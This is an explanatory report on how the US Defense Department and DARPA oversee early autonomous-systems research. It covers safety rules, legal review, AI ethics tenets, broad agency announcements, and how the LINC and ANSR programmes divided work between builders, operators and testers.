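A drone that strays from a test range can hit a house or another aircraft, so the people who run the range normally have to approve its flights. They ask what the drone does when it loses its radio link, how far it could travel and who can bring it down. If it could reach the range boundary, a common safeguard is a flight termination system, a separate device that can end the flight whatever the main software is doing.

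The range also needs a margin. If the drone flies at 30 metres per second, takes three seconds to detect a lost link and needs another five to come down, it can travel 240 metres before it lands. Its permitted flight area has to end at least that far inside the boundary, and further if there is wind.

During the research, the range safety officer has a dependable way to stop the drone, but uses it when the drone is at risk of crossing the range boundary and does not need to know whether it has mistaken a tractor for a truck. A military service that buys the drone may not want the stop device, since an enemy could try to trigger it. The safety pilots in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme in which software flew a fighter jet, were also a precaution for the tests.

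For weapon systems, Directive 3000.09 also requires safety engineering under Military Standard 882E, the department's method of ranking hazards by severity and likelihood. Under the standard, software that controls something dangerous falls into the highest control category, and needs the most thorough checks, when no person or other system can step in. This could push designers to build a better stop function. But the standard deals with mishaps, which are unintended deaths, injuries and damage, so the armed drone picking and destroying a truck as designed, without consulting anyone, would not count as one.

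### Legal review

Legal review is the rule that most directly protects people outside the project, such as civilians near a target or soldiers trying to surrender, but it comes late. The U.S. Department of Defense requires lawyers to review the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons for compliance with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. If a weapon needs senior approval, lawyers must complete a preliminary review before formal development and a final one before fielding.

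Lawyers reviewing the armed search drone would need to know whether it can tell military trucks from civilian ones well enough for a commander to use it lawfully, and in what surroundings. They couldn't find this out during applied research, because nobody would have settled the warhead, the targets or the acceptable error rate yet. That is a sound practical reason to tie the review to acquisition. The demonstration against the empty truck therefore probably doesn't need a review, since nobody yet intends to acquire anything.

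Other countries are formally required to begin legal review earlier. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states to consider whether a new weapon would be lawful while they are studying or developing it, as well as when they acquire it. The United States is not a party to the protocol.

### Principles for any AI project

The department's AI ethical principles can apply even to the unarmed drone, because they cover AI capabilities in general. The Secretary of Defense adopted them in February 2020. There are five:

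- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant people understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation.
- Reliable: the AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses.
- Governable: the department can disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

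For the search drone, traceability would mean keeping a record of the images used to train it to recognise trucks. Governability would mean a stop function, although the principle refers to deployed systems and so leaves open how early anyone has to build one. Reliability is difficult to apply to basic research, since the mathematics of searching with an unreliable sensor has no defined use yet. The principles also bind only the department and its personnel, so a university performer would ordinarily have to follow them only if the award required it.

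Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the Defense Department's AI ethical principles. That requirement does not cover the drone while it is unarmed, so until then the principles' legal force comes from the Secretary of Defense's memorandum.

In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense issued a memorandum adding six "responsible AI" tenets for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, warfighters' trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, the validation of requirements, the wider responsible-AI community and the workforce. Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's review of the subject, told NPR that the tenets were "something that the department has signaled that should be implemented", as KJZZ reported.

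The tenets were also meant from the start to help the department adopt AI faster, on the theory that soldiers will use systems they trust. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the report of that review, published on 14 October 2026, describes this aim and how the Secretary's AI strategy of January 2026 has since changed the emphasis. "Responsible AI" began as a set of limits on the department's AI. Under the strategy, it also includes using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Such policies could include an AI company's ban on some military use of its model.

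### Ten projects out of 378

The auditors' survey is the best public evidence on whether projects follow the tenets. Ten parts of the department each answered questions about one AI project. Four respondents had requirements that weren't aligned with the tenets, three were unsure about monitoring after deployment, and six said their offices had identified risks in operational use.

News accounts differ on how far the requirements fell short. KJZZ reported that they were not "aligned", which could mean that only some were. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that no requirements matched the tenets in these four cases. Engineers build to requirements, so if none of the search drone's requirements mentions an operator's ability to stop it, a contractor can deliver exactly what the department ordered without a stop function.

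The results for governance were better. All ten had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, but only seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.

Ten projects are too few to establish how common any of this is. The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. The ten were not a random sample, and the auditors warned against generalising from them. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 12% and 74%. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it can't measure the effects of the January 2026 strategy.

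A further limit for research projects is that DARPA is not one of the ten organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the findings, lists them as the military services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The post describes one response that bears on research, in which the Air Force said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics. If a performer keeps such information to itself during the research, a later user may have no right to it.

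The findings about the department's central bodies don't depend on the sample. Officials thought the responsible-AI office was unlikely to fill its seven vacant posts during a reorganisation. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for carrying out the tenets were incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during those months. The department accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing.

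A programme manager who wanted help applying the tenets to the search drone would therefore be asking an office of three people. A project at that stage gets little oversight unless someone working on it takes an interest.

### Early or late oversight

People disagree about whether more oversight rules should apply to early research. Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in a January 2026 speech that staffing and committee cycles of months and years were unacceptable. In his view, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reported. He was speaking of military AI in general, but there is a more specific case for delaying oversight of research. Much of the work will never become a weapon, and a university group without compliance staff may decide not to bid if the paperwork is heavy. Early reviewers might also have nothing to examine, since researchers working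 on search software can't yet say how a weapon would select targets or how commanders would use it.

The argument for starting early is that some design choices are very hard to reverse. Suppose two performers build armed search drones. The first uses separate software components to estimate where trucks are, choose one and issue the attack command. The second trains a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and attack commands. Both drones hit the empty truck. Two years later, reviewers want an operator to approve each target after seeing why the drone chose it. The first performer can display the estimate and add an approval step between the choice and the attack. The second can block the attack command until an operator presses a button, but the network may not produce a separate choice of target for the operator to examine. Providing one could require redesigning,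 retraining and retesting the system.

Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly told Military Times that human judgment over a military AI system requires a robust understanding of its operating boundaries, which people gain through development, testing and training. An operator who first sees the drone at the end of that process has missed much of the evidence about where it fails.

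Some evidence suggests that early checks need not slow a project down. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes a separate study in which GAO compared weapons testing with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly and collect users' opinions throughout development. The department's policies for its main acquisition routes largely omitted these practices. The department agreed with seven of the thirteen recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which would have required the Navy to formalise continuing user input in its test plans. The Navy said its existing policy already covered this. The study was about delivering good weapons quickly and did not examine human judgment or DARPA's projects, so it supports early oversight only indirectly.

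Part of the disagreement is about cost. Building an oversight feature into every project is cheaper than adding it later to those that become weapons when *c* is less than *p* × *R*, where *c* is the cost per project of building it in, *p* is the share of projects that become weapons, and *R* is the cost per project of adding it later. If keeping a usable record of the software's estimates costs $100,000 at the start and $3 million after a redesign, doing it early saves money when more than one project in thirty becomes a weapon. If an early review by senior officials costs $1 million in time and delay and would save the same $3 million, it saves money only when more than one in three does. These figures are invented, but the contrast is probably realistic. The objection to early rules is therefore strong for full reviews of basic research but weak for records, stop functions and a place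 in the software for human input. It is weaker still for projects such as ground combat robots, which are likely from the start to become weapons.

The calculation also depends on somebody paying for the redesign. By the first senior review, the performer may have a working prototype, a military service may want it, and the redesign could delay the work by a year. The officials can insist on the change, but because their standard has no fixed minimum, they could easily conclude that the level of human judgment the prototype already allows is appropriate.

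## How a broad agency announcement selects proposals

Giving an operator a way to understand and stop a search drone is easiest before the drone has been designed. For many DARPA projects, the first public document in which the agency could ask for this is a broad agency announcement (BAA). BAAs cover basic and applied research, as well as development that DARPA's guide describes as "not related to the development of a specific system or hardware procurement".

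### How it differs from other calls

When the government knows what it wants, it normally issues a request for proposals. If the army wanted a company to develop a search drone that flies for ninety minutes and carries a particular camera, it would put those requirements in a statement of work, and every bidder would offer to do the same job. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal contracts. Under Part 35 of its rewritten version, the *FAR Overhaul*, officials should choose the offer that best meets the requirement at a fair and reasonable cost.

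A BAA has no common statement of work. One team may propose a single sophisticated drone, another many cheap ones, and a third software for spotting vehicles in poor light. Reviewers therefore judge each proposal on its own merits rather than ranking it against the others.

A BAA is a call for proposals that can lead to a contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. Agencies use contracts when they are mainly acquiring something for the government's own use, and should use grants or cooperative agreements when they are mainly supporting research for another public purpose. If DARPA intends to offer only grants and similar awards, it issues a "research announcement", which otherwise works in much the same way as a BAA.

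A prize pays for a result that a team has already achieved. In its 2005 Grand Challenge, DARPA offered $2 million to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a desert course fastest, and the teams had to find their own funding. A prize for the search drone could reward a good stop function, but DARPA would have little control over how the teams developed it.

### The legal basis and its new numbers

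Federal agencies must normally hold a full and open competition before they award a contract. Proposals submitted under a BAA can be for quite different work, so the FAR specifically counts selection through a BAA as a competitive procedure (section 6.102(d)(2), in *Part 6*). The procedure is in *35.016 Broad agency announcement* (2025). The agency must publish its research interest, its selection criteria and their relative importance, the period for submitting proposals, and instructions for preparing them. It must evaluate proposals through a peer or scientific review. Officials select proposals mainly on technical quality, importance to the agency's programmes and available funds, and also consider cost to the extent appropriate.

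In 2025, an executive order began a rewrite of the FAR. According to the law firm Wiley's *Decoding the FAR Overhaul*, officials publish the revised parts as they complete them, agencies adopt them through "deviations" from the existing regulation, and final rules are to follow. The new competition rules appeared on 27 June 2025, according to *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025). In the new text, section 35.016 has become 35.102, and 6.102(d)(2) has become 6.101(b)(3)(ii). Section 6.102 now covers competitions from which an agency has excluded some sources, as Part 6 of the *FAR Overhaul* shows.

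GSA, which manages much of the government's purchasing, describes the new BAA rule as plainer language with the same core substance, and that is mostly right. The new text keeps the restriction on specific systems but omits a sentence explaining that BAAs are for study and experiments that advance the state of the art or increase knowledge, "rather than focusing on a specific system or hardware solution". The omission may give agencies slightly more room to argue that a fairly definite prototype still counts as research.

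DARPA has continued to cite the old numbers. They appear in *Precision Inertial Navigation & Positioning On an Integrated Tesseract (PINPOINT)* (2026), a call issued on 6 August, and in a wider call from the agency's Defense Sciences Office three weeks later. This is probably harmless, since the codified regulation still used those numbers in October 2025 and the overhaul had yet to reach formal rule-making. But readers will not find 6.102(d)(2) in the new text. Giving both the old and new numbers is safer for now, as an article in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) does for a neighbouring rule.

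### What an announcement can and cannot do

Under DARPA's guide, officials must use another kind of solicitation if they need a specific system, or if they need supplies or services, even when research money pays for them. They could use a BAA to seek research on how one soldier can supervise eight search drones without accepting their false reports, but not to have a particular stop button fitted to an existing drone.

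Officials may use a broad agency announcement only if they can reasonably expect meaningful proposals with different technical approaches. This favours stating an oversight requirement as a result to achieve. For example, a programme manager can require that an operator be able to halt a drone within two seconds, and let proposers choose between a button, a spoken command and a system that stops the drone unless someone keeps giving consent.

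BAAs can cover more than laboratory work. The Defense Department may use them for budget categories 6.1 to 6.4, according to CustomsMobile's *235.016 Broad agency announcement*, an unofficial copy of a rule in the department's supplement to the FAR. DARPA works only in the first three categories, but a military service could use a BAA for a 6.4 prototype that is one step from formal development.

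An award under a BAA allows a performer to study armed search, for example, but does not give approval to develop or field the result as a weapon. The head of DARPA's contracts office, or a designee, approves the text of the announcement, and the director of a technical office normally approves the choice of proposals. Neither official carries out senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 or has to make the findings that those reviews require.

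Research on oversight fits a BAA well because knowledge about how people supervise machines applies to more than one product. For example, a study of how quickly soldiers notice a drone's mistakes would be useful to several later projects, including ones not yet planned.

### From the first draft to the award

DARPA issues two kinds of BAA. A programme-specific BAA is for proposals that address one common problem, and its opening section generally includes the programme's technical goals, metrics and thresholds. An office-wide BAA covers the interests of a whole technical office and usually stays open for a year. A team with a new way of supervising drones could propose it under an office-wide BAA without waiting for a programme manager to start a programme on it.

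For a programme-specific BAA, the programme manager writes the draft from a template. DARPA's guide lists matters to examine and address in the text, such as security clearances, intellectual property, human subjects and who will test the results. The last item is whether there are "any Ethical, Legal, or Societal Implications (ELSI) concerns". This item does not mention human oversight, and the guide does not describe what an adequate answer would contain. The director of the technical office and legal, security, contracting, public affairs and small-business staff then review the draft. The guide does not specifically assign any of them to check what the announcement requires for operators.

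Before proposals arrive, programme managers may talk openly with possible proposers, often at a meeting called a Proposers Day. If a company asks there whether operator control will count in the evaluation, and the answer adds to the published text, DARPA must make the answer available to everyone, typically in a list of questions and answers. DARPA will probably have to amend the announcement if the answer contradicts it. The announcement prevails over anything said at the meeting, so a programme manager who cares about oversight has to write it into the announcement.

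Many announcements ask first for an abstract, a short outline that saves a team from writing a full proposal DARPA doesn't want. The guide doesn't prescribe how to review abstracts. The programme manager can decide alone whether to encourage a full proposal, and should reply within 30 days. A team advised against submitting a full proposal may normally do so anyway.

At least three government reviewers read each full proposal if any award in the programme is expected to exceed $2 million. For smaller awards, one reviewer can be enough, and that reviewer may be the programme manager. Outside experts may advise on sections within their expertise. Each reviewer describes the proposal's strengths and weaknesses under every published criterion and marks it "selectable" or "not selectable". A selectable proposal has more good points than bad, and no faults that would need extensive negotiation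 or a new proposal to fix.

Reviewers may not compare proposals, give scores in place of explanations, or use what they know about a proposer from elsewhere. They may not apply a criterion missing from the announcement, since a losing proposer could then win a formal protest.

DARPA's standard criteria for selecting proposals are overall scientific and technical merit, potential contribution and relevance to DARPA's mission, and cost realism, which is whether the proposed costs are believable for the work. None of these mentions the people who will operate the resulting technology. Programme managers may add other criteria.

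The programme manager then recommends which proposals to fund. At this stage the manager may compare proposals with one another, considering the budget and the mix of risks, and may overrule the reviewers by giving a written reason. The director of the technical office usually makes the final decision. A director who disagrees with the recommendation can order a new evaluation, make a different selection, or have the programme manager cancel the announcement and reissue it with clearer objectives. The guide's sample schedule allows 28 days for the whole process, starting the day the proposals arrive.

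After DARPA selects a proposal, a contracting officer negotiates the terms with the proposer, and DARPA can still decide not to make an award. It can also offer to fund part of the work, in which case the proposer submits a reduced plan. Partial funding is a risk for oversight because a study of operators may be a separate task that is easy to remove. A proposal could win partly because of its oversight plan and then lose that plan before work began if DARPA paid for the search software but not for the tests with soldiers.

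### Three recent announcements

DARPA published the guide in December 2023. Three later office-wide calls show how its offices have applied the procedure: the *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025), the *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026) and the Defense Sciences Office call issued on 28 August 2026.

| Document | First step | Full proposal after a negative reply | Criteria, most important first |
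|---|---|---|---|
| Guide, December 2023 | Abstract is optional | Normally allowed | Each announcement sets the order |
| Information Innovation Office, November 2025 | Abstract is required | DARPA will not review it | Merit, relevance, resilient software, cost realism |
| Information Processing Techniques Office, June 2026 | Abstract is required | Not allowed | For abstracts: technical comprehension, technical ability, cost |
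| Defense Sciences Office, August 2026 | Executive summary or abstract is required | Allowed | Merit, relevance, cost and schedule realism |

The abstract has become much more important because, under two of the three calls, a negative reply to those few pages eliminates the team. The guide permits this but treats it as a special arrangement. The Information Processing Techniques Office will not review information it hasn't explicitly requested, so a team that wants credit for operator control would do better to describe it as part of the technical approach than in a separate section.

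None of the lists in the table includes human oversight as a separate criterion, but two of the offices have a research interest close to it. DARPA's Information Innovation Office wanted trustworthy AI, which it defined to include systems that "interact appropriately with humans". The Information Processing Techniques Office wants to reduce the risk that machines' actions diverge from human interests. A proposal on supervising the search drone would fit either interest. A proposal for a faster drone with poor operator controls might also be eligible, because both offices consider revolutionary work outside their listed interests.

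The resilient-software criterion shows that an office can add a subject to the standard list and rank it above cost. Where it applies, proposers must present a feasible plan for delivering secure software. When appropriate, they should use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for producing software along with evidence that a computer can check. For an armed search drone, formal methods might prove that the software never moves from tracking to attacking without the operator's consent. They would not show that the operator understood the request for consent, but an office could add another criterion for that. G2Xchange's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025) lists amendments to the call from May and June 2026, so the criteria may have changed since the first version.

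The Defense Sciences Office's criteria could help or harm oversight. The merit criterion requires a proposal to identify major technical risks and explain how the team will reduce them, and a careful reviewer could treat the drone's false reports as one of those risks. But the last criterion favours a schedule that "aggressively pursues performance metrics". A team that sets aside three months for approvals and tests with soldiers may look slow unless one of the metrics concerns the soldiers.

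### Two proposals for the search drone

Suppose a company and a university respond to a programme-specific BAA for the search drone. Each asks for $3 million and supports the figures in its proposal with early test results, but DARPA can afford to fund only one. All figures in this example are invented.

| | Company | University |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles found | 90% | 80% |
| Time to search the valley | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
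| Time for the operator to halt the drone | 8 seconds | 1 second |
| False reports that operators reject | Not tested | 85% |

In the first version of the announcement, the programme manager asks for a drone that finds at least 75% of vehicles within 45 minutes and doesn't mention operators. Both proposals pass, and the reviewers probably mark both selectable. A reviewer may praise the university's stop function, since "merit" and "relevance" are broad terms, but can't fault the company for missing a goal that the announcement doesn't contain. When the programme manager compares the two, the company will probably win because it has better results on every measure in the announcement.

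Now suppose the programme manager adds a goal that the drone must "support effective human oversight". The company includes a paragraph about its stop button. A good reviewer will notice how far the drone could fly in the eight seconds it takes to halt and record this as a weakness. Another may decide that a working button is enough, because the announcement gives no figure. The result depends heavily on who reads the proposals.

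In the third version, the programme manager sets a metric that requires an operator supervising four drones to be able to halt any of them within two seconds and to reject at least 80% of false reports. The company's proposal fails the first part and has no evidence on the second. Fixing these problems would probably take a new proposal, so reviewers have good grounds to mark it not selectable, and the university wins.

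That last result is a little artificial, because the company would have read the announcement and written a different proposal. It might have hired someone who designs operator screens, cut the halting time to two seconds and accepted a slightly slower search. A metric is probably most valuable because it changes teams' designs before any reviewer sees them, including those of teams that care only about winning.

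A metric can still be badly designed. If the test uses only obvious false reports, such as a haystack that the drone has labelled as a truck, operators will reject nearly all of them and the 80% will mean little. The programme manager could also overrule the reviewers and fund the company, but would have to explain in writing why the programme should pay for a drone that misses the programme's target. In the first version, nobody would have to explain why the proposal with the better stop function was rejected.

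### How much discretion programme managers should have

The main argument for giving programme managers this much freedom is that it helps new ideas get funded. A group of reviewers often finds it easier to agree on a familiar approach than on a strange one, but a DARPA programme manager can recommend a proposal that the reviewers rejected. This freedom can also benefit oversight research. For example, a fixed rule requiring a stop button on every drone would have done little for a team with a new way to supervise a hundred drones at once, because the difficulty in that case is knowing which drone to stop.

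The process also has the advantage of speed. The review schedule is 28 days, and DARPA's Defense Sciences Office offers some awards of up to $2 million within 30 days of notifying the successful proposer. Sending every draft announcement to the department's understaffed responsible-AI office would slow the process and might not improve the drafts much.

One objection to this process is that human oversight depends on what one person thinks to write. For a programme-specific BAA, the programme manager drafts the goals, chooses the reviewers, normally serves as one of them and recommends the winners. To check this power, DARPA requires reviewers to declare conflicts of interest, involves lawyers and contracting staff, and gives its deputy director a randomly selected review file to examine each quarter. These controls mostly test whether officials applied the announcement fairly, and reviewers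 can apply it fairly and still not consider the operator if it doesn't mention one.

The ban on unpublished criteria protects proposers from hidden preferences, but it also makes it hard to fix an announcement that omits operator control from its criteria. A reviewer who notices the omission after proposals arrive can't mark teams down on that basis. The office director would have to insist on a new announcement, which would delay the programme by months.

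The arguments from new ideas and speed support freedom to choose among designs and proposals, but they give much less reason to let a programme manager ignore operators altogether. DARPA could require every announcement for a goal-directed agent to include either an oversight metric or a sentence explaining why none is needed. Writing that would take perhaps an hour and would not prescribe a design. DARPA already does something similar for research on human subjects. The drafting list includes a question about it, and the programme manager must tell the office director if a recommended proposal involves it. The guide has no equivalent step for the soldiers who would later supervise the drone.

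## How the work and the money are divided among partners

Once DARPA has selected a proposal for the search drone, someone has to build the stop function and someone else should test it. In a larger programme, several organisations share this work. DARPA divides the programme into technical areas, each with its own description, proposals and awards. A requirement concerning the operator can belong to one area, or it can be left unassigned.

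DARPA's 2021 announcement *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)*, for example, sought controllers that could respond to events nobody had predicted at design time, for use in ground vehicles, ships, drone swarms and robots. The controllers also had to give the operator guidance and situational awareness, meaning an up-to-date understanding of what the machine is doing and what it can still do.

### A controller that relearns a damaged machine

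Control software usually relies on a fixed model of how a machine responds to commands. Suppose a small tracked robot can turn at up to 45 degrees per second, and damage to a track then reduces its turning speed to 60% of what the software expects. The operator commands a turn of 20 degrees per second, but the sensors measure 12. A LINC controller would compare the measurement with its model, correct the model, and drive the motors harder until the robot turned at 20 again. It would also have to recalculate the robot's limits, since the fastest possible turn is now 27 degrees per second.

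When a controller compensates well for damage, the operator may notice nothing until an obstacle requires a turn of 40, so the operator needs another way to detect the damage.

DARPA's example was a very long ship in a channel with a strong crosswind. The harbour pilot speeds up to keep the ship steerable, and the water flowing past the hull pulls it to one side. The pilot corrects, the pull switches sides, and the ship swings until it runs aground. DARPA says the displays on a ship in a recent accident of this kind gave no cue for corrective action.

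### Two technical areas and a test team

LINC had a technical area for control (TA1) and another for the operator (TA2). The 2021 announcement invited proposals only for the control area.

| Part of LINC | Work | Who could do it | Planned start | Money announced in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control area | Detect changed behaviour, restore control, recalculate limits | Teams that answered the 2021 announcement | Month 0 | Up to $24 million |
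| Operator area | Turn the new limits into options and cues for the operator | Teams that answered a later call, open to all except the test team | Month 18 | None stated |
| Integrated test and development | Run exercises and tests, supply shared software tools | A member of the government's team | Month 0 | None stated |

Performers in the operator area had two tasks: to calculate which actions were still safe, then to communicate them quickly and clearly. For example, a display could show a driver that turning the steering wheel 90 degrees would still produce a controllable turn. DARPA thought that operators lose trust in guidance that keeps changing without explanation, and that alerts designed in advance for particular tasks can mislead the driver of a modified vehicle.

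DARPA planned the programme in three phases over 48 months, with seven exercises and a test towards the end of each phase.

| Phase | Length | Maximum for the control area | Planned machine | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | $10.3 million | A small army robot based on the iRobot PackBot | The control-area performer |
| 1 | 15 months | $8.4 million | A more complex vehicle, such as a pick-up truck carrying a water container | A person sending commands by radio |
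| 2 | 15 months | $5.3 million | A militarily relevant system of similar complexity | A person or an autonomous system |

### Who was answerable for the operator

For the first 18 months, no performer was responsible for informing the operator. The control-area teams drove the robot themselves in the exercises, and DARPA planned to judge those exercises by the time taken and the number of upsets or failures. An engineer who had written the controller could easily score well without any display that a soldier would understand.

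The control-area teams had one duty towards the later work, which was to deliver an application programming interface (API) by month 10. The API, a defined way for one program to pass data to another, would carry the learned model and the new limits to the operator area. The operator-area performers, who needed this information, would not start until month 18. If the API carried the limit of 27 degrees per second but not the uncertainty in that estimate, they would have to request a change to existing software.

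DARPA had good reasons to delay the main awards for operator work. Nobody could design a useful display without knowing what the controller could learn, and DARPA reserved the right to revise the operator area after seeing the Phase 0 results. Waiting also meant it wouldn't pay for displays if the controllers didn't work. But these reasons don't explain why DARPA didn't require anyone with operator expertise to help design the interface. One adviser would have cost little compared with the $10.3 million available for Phase 0.

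The programme manager was therefore answerable for the operator during Phase 0. DOT&E's *LINC* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's operational test office, names John-Francis Mergen as the project lead. The programme's stated purpose also depended on the operator area, since DARPA's *LINC* says communication about control updates lets the operator "maintain effective control and trust in the platform".

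LINC's definition of "operator" also left a gap because it included autonomous controllers. A team could satisfy some requirements by sending the new limits to another program, which can read a hundred values a second. A test with an autonomous operator would not show whether a tired soldier, who needs two or three values clearly presented, could use them.

The operator area's description is also mostly about informing and cueing people. It includes no requirement for a way to reject an updated control law, the rule that turns commands and sensor readings into motor signals. That makes sense for a robot about to tip over, because it could fall while waiting for consent. For an armed drone with the same design, it is unclear whether a control law that changes during a mission would count as a change to the weapon, after which Directive 3000.09 requires new tests.

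### What the performers did

Peraton Labs, a research company in New Jersey, won a LINC contract on 3 November 2022, more than a year after DARPA posted the announcement. According to HigherGov's *DARPA Learning Introspective Control (LINC) Program* (2023), a copy of the official notice, the contract started at $3.6 million and could reach $9.3 million if the government exercised every option. That was about 39% of the maximum for the control area. A Navy contracting office issued the contract, so the official responsible for its terms did not work for DARPA.

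Peraton won its award under the announcement for control work only. *Peraton Labs to help develop artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, described both technical areas when it reported the award, which could suggest that Peraton was responsible for both. HigherGov also lists a February 2023 LINC contract with Saab, Inc., under a different announcement. DARPA had planned a separate call for the operator area, but the different announcement number alone does not show that Saab worked on it.

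Another control-area team came from the California Institute of Technology and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The acknowledgements in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Spectral Expansion for Planning with Dynamical Systems* (2024) credit the team's members with planning, control, localisation, mapping, software and experiments. They credit no one with operator displays, which is what one would expect from a team hired for the control area.

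*MAGIC-VFM* (2024) presents that team's controller and describes LINC exercises at Sandia National Laboratories in 2023. In one exercise, the robot drove along a course about 0.9 metres wide, with roughly 0.25 metres to spare on each side. Its tracks' performance deteriorated during the run in ways hidden from the team, and a robot whose controller adapted too slowly was more likely to hit the walls. In another, the robot had to stay upright and under control on a carpeted ramp with varying grip. These are demanding tests of a controller, but the robot could pass them even if the person at the console never realised that a track was failing.

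### Keeping testers separate from builders

DARPA barred members of LINC's test team from bidding for the other two areas or joining a team that did, because performers have an interest in good test results. The testers chose the challenge problems, collected the data and had to publish results within 30 days. They also had to understand each team's approach well enough to find its weaknesses.

The procedure made it difficult to prepare a controller for one course. Teams received the exact dimensions before each exercise but not before the test at the end of a phase. That test took place on the government's machine. The testers could switch off sensors, add unbalanced loads, or drain water from a tank on the robot while it was moving. The robot's cameras did not show the inside of the tank, so the controller had to detect the change from how the robot moved.

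Proposers must disclose conflicts of interest, meaning roles that might bias their work, and include a plan for dealing with them. DARPA also prohibits a company from advising the agency under a technical support contract while doing research for it.

DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) made evaluation a technical area that outside organisations could bid for. ANSR combines neural networks with explicit rules and logical reasoning. DARPA planned these awards:

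- several for algorithms;
- up to two for assurance, which is evidence that the algorithms behave as specified;
- up to two for the aircraft or other platforms and the demonstrations;
- one for evaluation.

A lead contractor for evaluation or platforms could not work in another area unless the teams were clearly separated. However, a single team could propose both algorithms and assurance, so the people who wrote the software could also write the argument that it was safe. Their knowledge of the software is a good reason to allow this, but the arrangement makes the independent evaluator more important. The evaluator had to test those arguments by changing the scenes where the software operated, such as by altering how people and vehicles moved. The target was a performance loss below 5%.

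ANSR also shows that an independent evaluator may have no clear oversight requirement to test. In its planned demonstration, an aircraft would survey a busy city after a soldier had marked the area of interest. The aircraft would also carry an "effects payload", a military term that can include weapons. DARPA wrote that delivery would be "gated by human on-the-loop". The word "gated" suggests that the aircraft waits for consent, which would put the human in the loop rather than on it. The descriptions of the four areas do not assign anyone to resolve this ambiguity or build the gate. The metrics included "human effort required", and a team could improve its score on that metric by having the system ask the soldier fewer questions.

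DARPA gave the evaluator the job of refining the metrics, so it could have proposed a better measure of human control. The last phase also included feedback from soldiers. By then, the programme would have been running for 33 months.

### Lead contractors, subcontractors and shared information

The organisation that holds an award, often called the prime contractor, can pay subcontractors to do part of the work. DARPA deals mainly with the prime contractor, which sets out each subcontractor's duties in a separate agreement. If an aircraft company leads the search drone project and hires a small firm to design the console, the two-second stop requirement binds the firm only if the company includes it in their agreement.

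LINC proposers had to list every task, the organisation mainly responsible for it, and the product or event that would complete it. The wording of the last item could greatly change what an organisation had to do. For example, a firm that only has to deliver a console can complete the task with almost any design. If the task instead ends when soldiers can halt any of four drones within two seconds, the firm has to involve soldiers in the work.

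DARPA also needed the performers to cooperate, although some might be competitors, so it included an associate contractor agreement in the LINC awards. Each performer had to keep in close contact with the others, define responsibilities for the interfaces between their systems, and sign a written agreement on exchanging information. They could use one another's confidential information only for LINC. If two performers could not agree about an interface, or one failed to deliver technical data on time, the contractor had to notify the programme manager, and the government would decide what to do.

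Suppose an operator-area team needs the controller's uncertainty about a turning limit, but the control-area team refuses to provide it because calculating it would slow the software. The programme manager can order a solution, but then has to choose between faster control and a better-informed operator. The manager will find it easier to favour the operator if the programme measures how well informed the operator is.

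A duty "flows down" when a contractor must repeat it in its subcontracts. DARPA required the associate contractor agreement to flow down wherever a subcontractor needed another performer's confidential information. Universities and non-profit performers also had to pass down detailed rules on foreign influence to any lower-tier organisation taking part directly in the research. The announcement has no similar rule for operator requirements. DARPA could write one, perhaps requiring every subcontractor whose work affects the stop function to meet the stopping time and supply test data.

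### Deciding whether to continue

LINC could continue past Phase 0 only if the test showed that the technology was feasible and useful. The government alone would then decide whether to take up each performer's options, which are later pieces of work with prices agreed in advance. Its choice would depend on progress against the metrics and on available money. DARPA planned to reduce the number of performers again after Phase 1.

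More recent calls use the same approach. In a 2025 programme announcement, DARPA reserved the right to fund only a first phase, or to make a second phase depend on the first phase's results and available funds.

These decisions can protect operators as well as public money if the metrics cover operators. LINC's schedule weakened that protection because the operator area would not yet exist at the first decision. A control-area team could reach Phase 1 with an excellent controller whose behaviour was very hard to explain, and the new operator-area team would then have to work with it. DARPA could still drop that controller after Phase 1, but by then it would have spent up to $18.7 million of the $24 million.

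### Four kinds of award

The type of award affects which duties a performer accepts and how those duties are passed on to its partners. LINC allowed procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and other transactions (OTs). Office-wide announcements may also allow grants.

| Award | Typical use | Source of its terms | How duties reach partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Research mainly for the government's own use | Federal and defence procurement rules, plus negotiated terms | Some clauses require the contractor to repeat them, and the contractor must add others itself |
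| Grant | Research for a public purpose, with little DARPA involvement | Federal grant rules and the department's research terms | The recipient passes on the conditions that apply and monitors its partners |
| Cooperative agreement | The same, with substantial DARPA involvement | The same | The same |
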